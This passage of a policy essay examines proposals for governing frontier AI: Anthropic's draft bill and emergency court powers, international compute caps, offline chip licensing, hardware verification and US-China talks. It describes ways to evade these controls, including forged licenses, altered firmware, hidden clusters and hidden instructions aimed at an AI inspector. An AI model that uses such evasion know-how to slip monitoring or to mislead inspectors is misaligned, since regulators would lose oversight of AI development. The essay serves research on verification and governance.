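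Anthropic said in June that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the company's framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, accuses Anthropic of breaking that condition. He argues that the draft is weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. He has a point, since the draft dropped automated research from the grounds for stopping a model but kept a broad override of state law.

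### Anthropic's defense and promised revision

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had turned its June ideas into a bill because congressional offices wanted to see what those ideas might look like. The bill did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. thezvi reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

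Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the harm thresholds from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them. California uses its thresholds mainly to decide what companies must assess and report, while Anthropic would use them to decide when a court may act. A threshold that is acceptable for reporting can be much too high for emergency court action.

He compared the proposed court-order power with existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He said the government's burden of proof should be high enough to prevent abuse, but not so high that it could never use the power. Zvi replied that a workplace regulator can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that losing control of advanced AI might be irreversible. Zvi welcomed the power to halt internal use as a big improvement on earlier proposals.

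Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the draft's court test would not necessarily prevent a repeat of the June shutdown. A president could still use export controls to punish a company, while an official worried about runaway research would have to persuade a judge.

Anthropic promised to narrow the override and clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. It was also considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop companies from choosing evaluators for their leniency. Cimino said the company would explore how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development, which the draft did not address. Amodei's November outline added a waiting period and a power to block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Congress would still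 need to decide how much evidence of danger the government needs before it can act.

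## An international limit on compute and how it could be verified

Opponents of any national rule can object that a company could move to a country without the rule, or that a foreign rival could continue its research. An international limit on compute would answer both objections if each government could check that the others were complying.

### Would the work move abroad?

A developer can quickly move its legal home to another country, but it can't take a data center with it, and it would have to buy new chips from the same few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. The United States already decides who may receive many of these chips, so it could refuse them to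 a company that left to avoid a rule. Research agents would be easier to move than a large training run because they don't all need to run at one site.

China is the harder case. The Institute for Progress estimates, based on its own unpublished work, that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. It also estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months. The American advantage in chip production is much larger, at 50 to 100 times, but Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented American chips. The White House says that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, a route that the November chip rule now restricts.

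A lead of eight months leaves room for a short delay but not for a pause lasting years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without making anyone else stop, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The Institute for Progress thinks much tighter chip controls and an end to distillation might at best extend the American lead to more than two years.

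### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would make a forbidden training run physically difficult as well as illegal.

The proposal doesn't settle on a threshold, but gives as examples 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. These limits are poorly matched, because a cluster of that size, about 100,000 H100s, would reach 10²⁵ operations in only three days at 40% of its peak speed. An expert panel would revise the training limit, using broad capability tests to see when new models match older ones with less compute.

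The controls would start in the supply chain. An international body would track the machines and parts needed to make advanced chips, and chipmakers would report how many chips they made and who bought them. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identifier so that inspectors could follow it from owner to owner. Governments could also set production quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs.

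Data centers with large clusters would need certification, and cloud providers would have to check customers who wanted a lot of compute. Regulators could also limit how many chips a data center connects at high speed.

Under a method called offline licensing, each chip would get an allowance of operations. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until its operator entered a new license from the regulator, which would not require an internet connection. If the allowance were 10²¹ operations, an H100 at 40% of its peak speed would use it up in about 29 days, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need 10,000 allowances. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by license.

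Al Ramiah and colleagues think engineers could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. But a skilled attacker might alter the firmware or forge a license. A stronger design, which would take several years to develop, would seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a small supervising processor. A simple cap on each chip would miss a training run split into many small pieces, but the processor could attach a receipt to each intermediate result, and an inspector could add up the receipts to find how much compute went into a finished model.

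A compute allowance would count inference as well as training, so unlike the Sanders-Casar threshold, it could limit research agents. It would also limit chatbots, so a regulator that wanted to slow only automated AI research would have to find out how each company used its allowance.

### A treaty that restricts research, and Plan A

People have been drafting treaties of this kind since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A much more detailed agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar limit, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. A council led by the United States and China would run the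 agreement, which might last for decades.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in 18 days but need about five years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore be nearly useless for a banned training run, as long as training methods stay the same.

Training methods will improve if research continues, so the agreement restricts research too. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, then in two years 16 H100s could train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today, in under seven months. The Institute for Progress estimates that the improvement is tenfold a year or more when better data and scaffolds are included. At tenfold a year, the same chips would need 18 days.

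To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument weakens as AI does more of the research, because a few people with many AI agents could replace a large team. A research ban would also be unusually vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

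The AI Futures Project would let AI development continue, but more slowly. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The United States and China would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that both countries could audit. They would then agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it for around ten years to work out how to align smarter AI.

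The planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume China would hide the rest and use them to build the most dangerous AI it could, which they calculate would take more than a decade. The plan therefore has an approximate deadline, whereas Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions in place until researchers solved alignment.

### Five ways to check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they were to practical use in April 2026. In the table, "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

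| Method | Maturity | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Who is supposed to have each chip | Unregistered chips, or what any chip is running |
| Location check | Near-term in software | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | What the chip is running |
| On-chip records | Needs research and development | How many operations a chip has done | What the operations were for |
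| Network limits | Near-term for cabling; speculative inside chips | That chips can't easily train one large model together | Whether each group of chips is running research agents |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | How many chips there are and how they are connected | What happens between visits |

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

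*c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

On-chip records are harder to make trustworthy. The H100 already counts its operations, but its firmware can access the counters, so a dishonest owner might change them. Tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. In a related method, the developer would regularly save a model's parameters during training and give inspectors a hash of each copy. Inspectors could later repeat the training between two copies and check that the result matched the second copy.

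Network limits are becoming somewhat less effective because researchers can now train models with much less data passing between chips. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though the largest of these runs is still only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

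Inspections could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors would count a data center's chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Power records and infrared satellite images could help them find undeclared sites, although neither would prove that a site was training AI.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least mature, with physical inspection as the main exception. The others might take six to eight years to develop and deploy. In his pessimistic case, chip production could spread to enough countries by about 2032 that nobody could require all manufacturers to include these mechanisms. He thinks the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, because a government's laboratory could alter individual chips but altering thousands would be impractical. He worries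 more about a backdoor inserted at the factory.

### Telling research agents from permitted inference

None of the five methods can identify automated AI research by itself. For example, a network limit strict enough to cripple ordinary training would barely affect AI agents' ability to exchange text and code. If 30,000 agents each produce 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they write only 12 megabytes a second in total. At that speed, sending a single full update of a trillion-parameter model would take nearly a day, at one byte per parameter.

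Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that the world should stop before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI development. Once such AI existed, they argued, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so a treaty signed now might already need those measures.

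Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, outlines a system that could provide them. It is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Devices on a data center's network cables record the traffic and give the foreign inspectors a hash of it. The data center keeps the traffic itself.
2. The inspectors choose random samples.
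3. The data center enters those samples into a sealed computer, which confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. The computer tells the inspectors only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether an approved model produced the text.

Cankaya expects a government that wants to cheat to be cautious, because one failure could expose it. But he considers banned work done by approved models the hardest violation to catch. His system would record what agents read and write, so a sample of those records could include an agent rewriting training code. Someone would still have to decide whether that code was for a frontier model or a permitted fraud detector. A mismatch might also come from a hardware fault, so the two countries would need a procedure for investigating mismatches before accusing each other.

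The Institute for Progress suggests that an AI inspector could read the confidential material, answer one question about it and then have its memory wiped, though a data center's owner might try to trick the inspector with hidden instructions. Some rules may be impossible to verify in principle, such as one that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes a model better aligned. Anthropic's exemption for safety work during its waiting period depends on a similar judgment about purpose.

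### The employees' letter and a verifiable data center

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress notes that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims that full automation was close and would pose serious risks. It finds some evidence that full automation is close, while the claim about serious risks rests more on qualitative arguments.

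The institute warns that without better verification, pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. By an optimistic count, only about 50 people worldwide work on the technology that could replace these measures.

It therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The consortium would give researchers chips to experiment on, since a good test cluster could cost tens of millions of dollars. It would also run a contest in which teams would make mock agreements about how to use their own clusters. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being detected or for proving that another team had broken one.

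Finally, the consortium would coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center, probably after several smaller pilots. The center would show whether the separate devices worked together on real AI workloads at a reasonable cost, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat them. Even if the center worked, China might distrust technology developed with the US government. The institute would prefer to involve other governments from the start, but considers speed more important.

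### Does arms control show that it could work?

Al Ramiah and colleagues are encouraged by the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, each of which has more than 190 members. International inspectors uncovered Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s, and countries have destroyed virtually all of their declared chemical weapons under supervision. Large data centers are also easy to find. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours summary of its interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, about 99% of relevant compute sits in large facilities that countries could declare. Verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new facility.

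The comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. Chips don't give off radiation that a border guard could detect, and a thief can copy a model's parameters but not a kilogram of uranium. Arms control agreements also fail. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Plan A's supporters take this as a reason to use the time a deal provides instead of expecting the deal to last.

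Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the ability to count chips doesn't make countries willing to give up control of them. Under Plan A, each side would leave its data centers open to destruction by the other as a deterrent. Friedman argues that this could tempt a country to attack first or to destroy the other's data centers during a false alarm. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains at length how governments would monitor everyone's chips, but not how they would make decisions together. This is a serious gap, because the two countries would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling.

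The incentives are uneven too. China is behind, so a limit that keeps the two countries level might suit it, while the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think racing could end in human extinction. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has much less reason to accept either the loss or the risk of abuse. Even Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at only 5% to 20%.

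Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, particularly weapons, to pose much more difficulty. A first agreement limited to large civilian data centers would avoid some of that difficulty, but each side would then worry about what the other's military was doing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep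 AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute or automated AI research, or a right to inspect data centers. Companies from both countries did sign voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

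The Institute for Progress would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. Friedman has doubts about Plan A but thinks the two countries could cooperate on crisis hotlines, mutual notifications and managed access to declared civilian clusters. The incident channel is a start on the hotlines. Managed access would require each government to let the other's inspectors into some of its most valuable data centers, and neither has publicly offered to do so.
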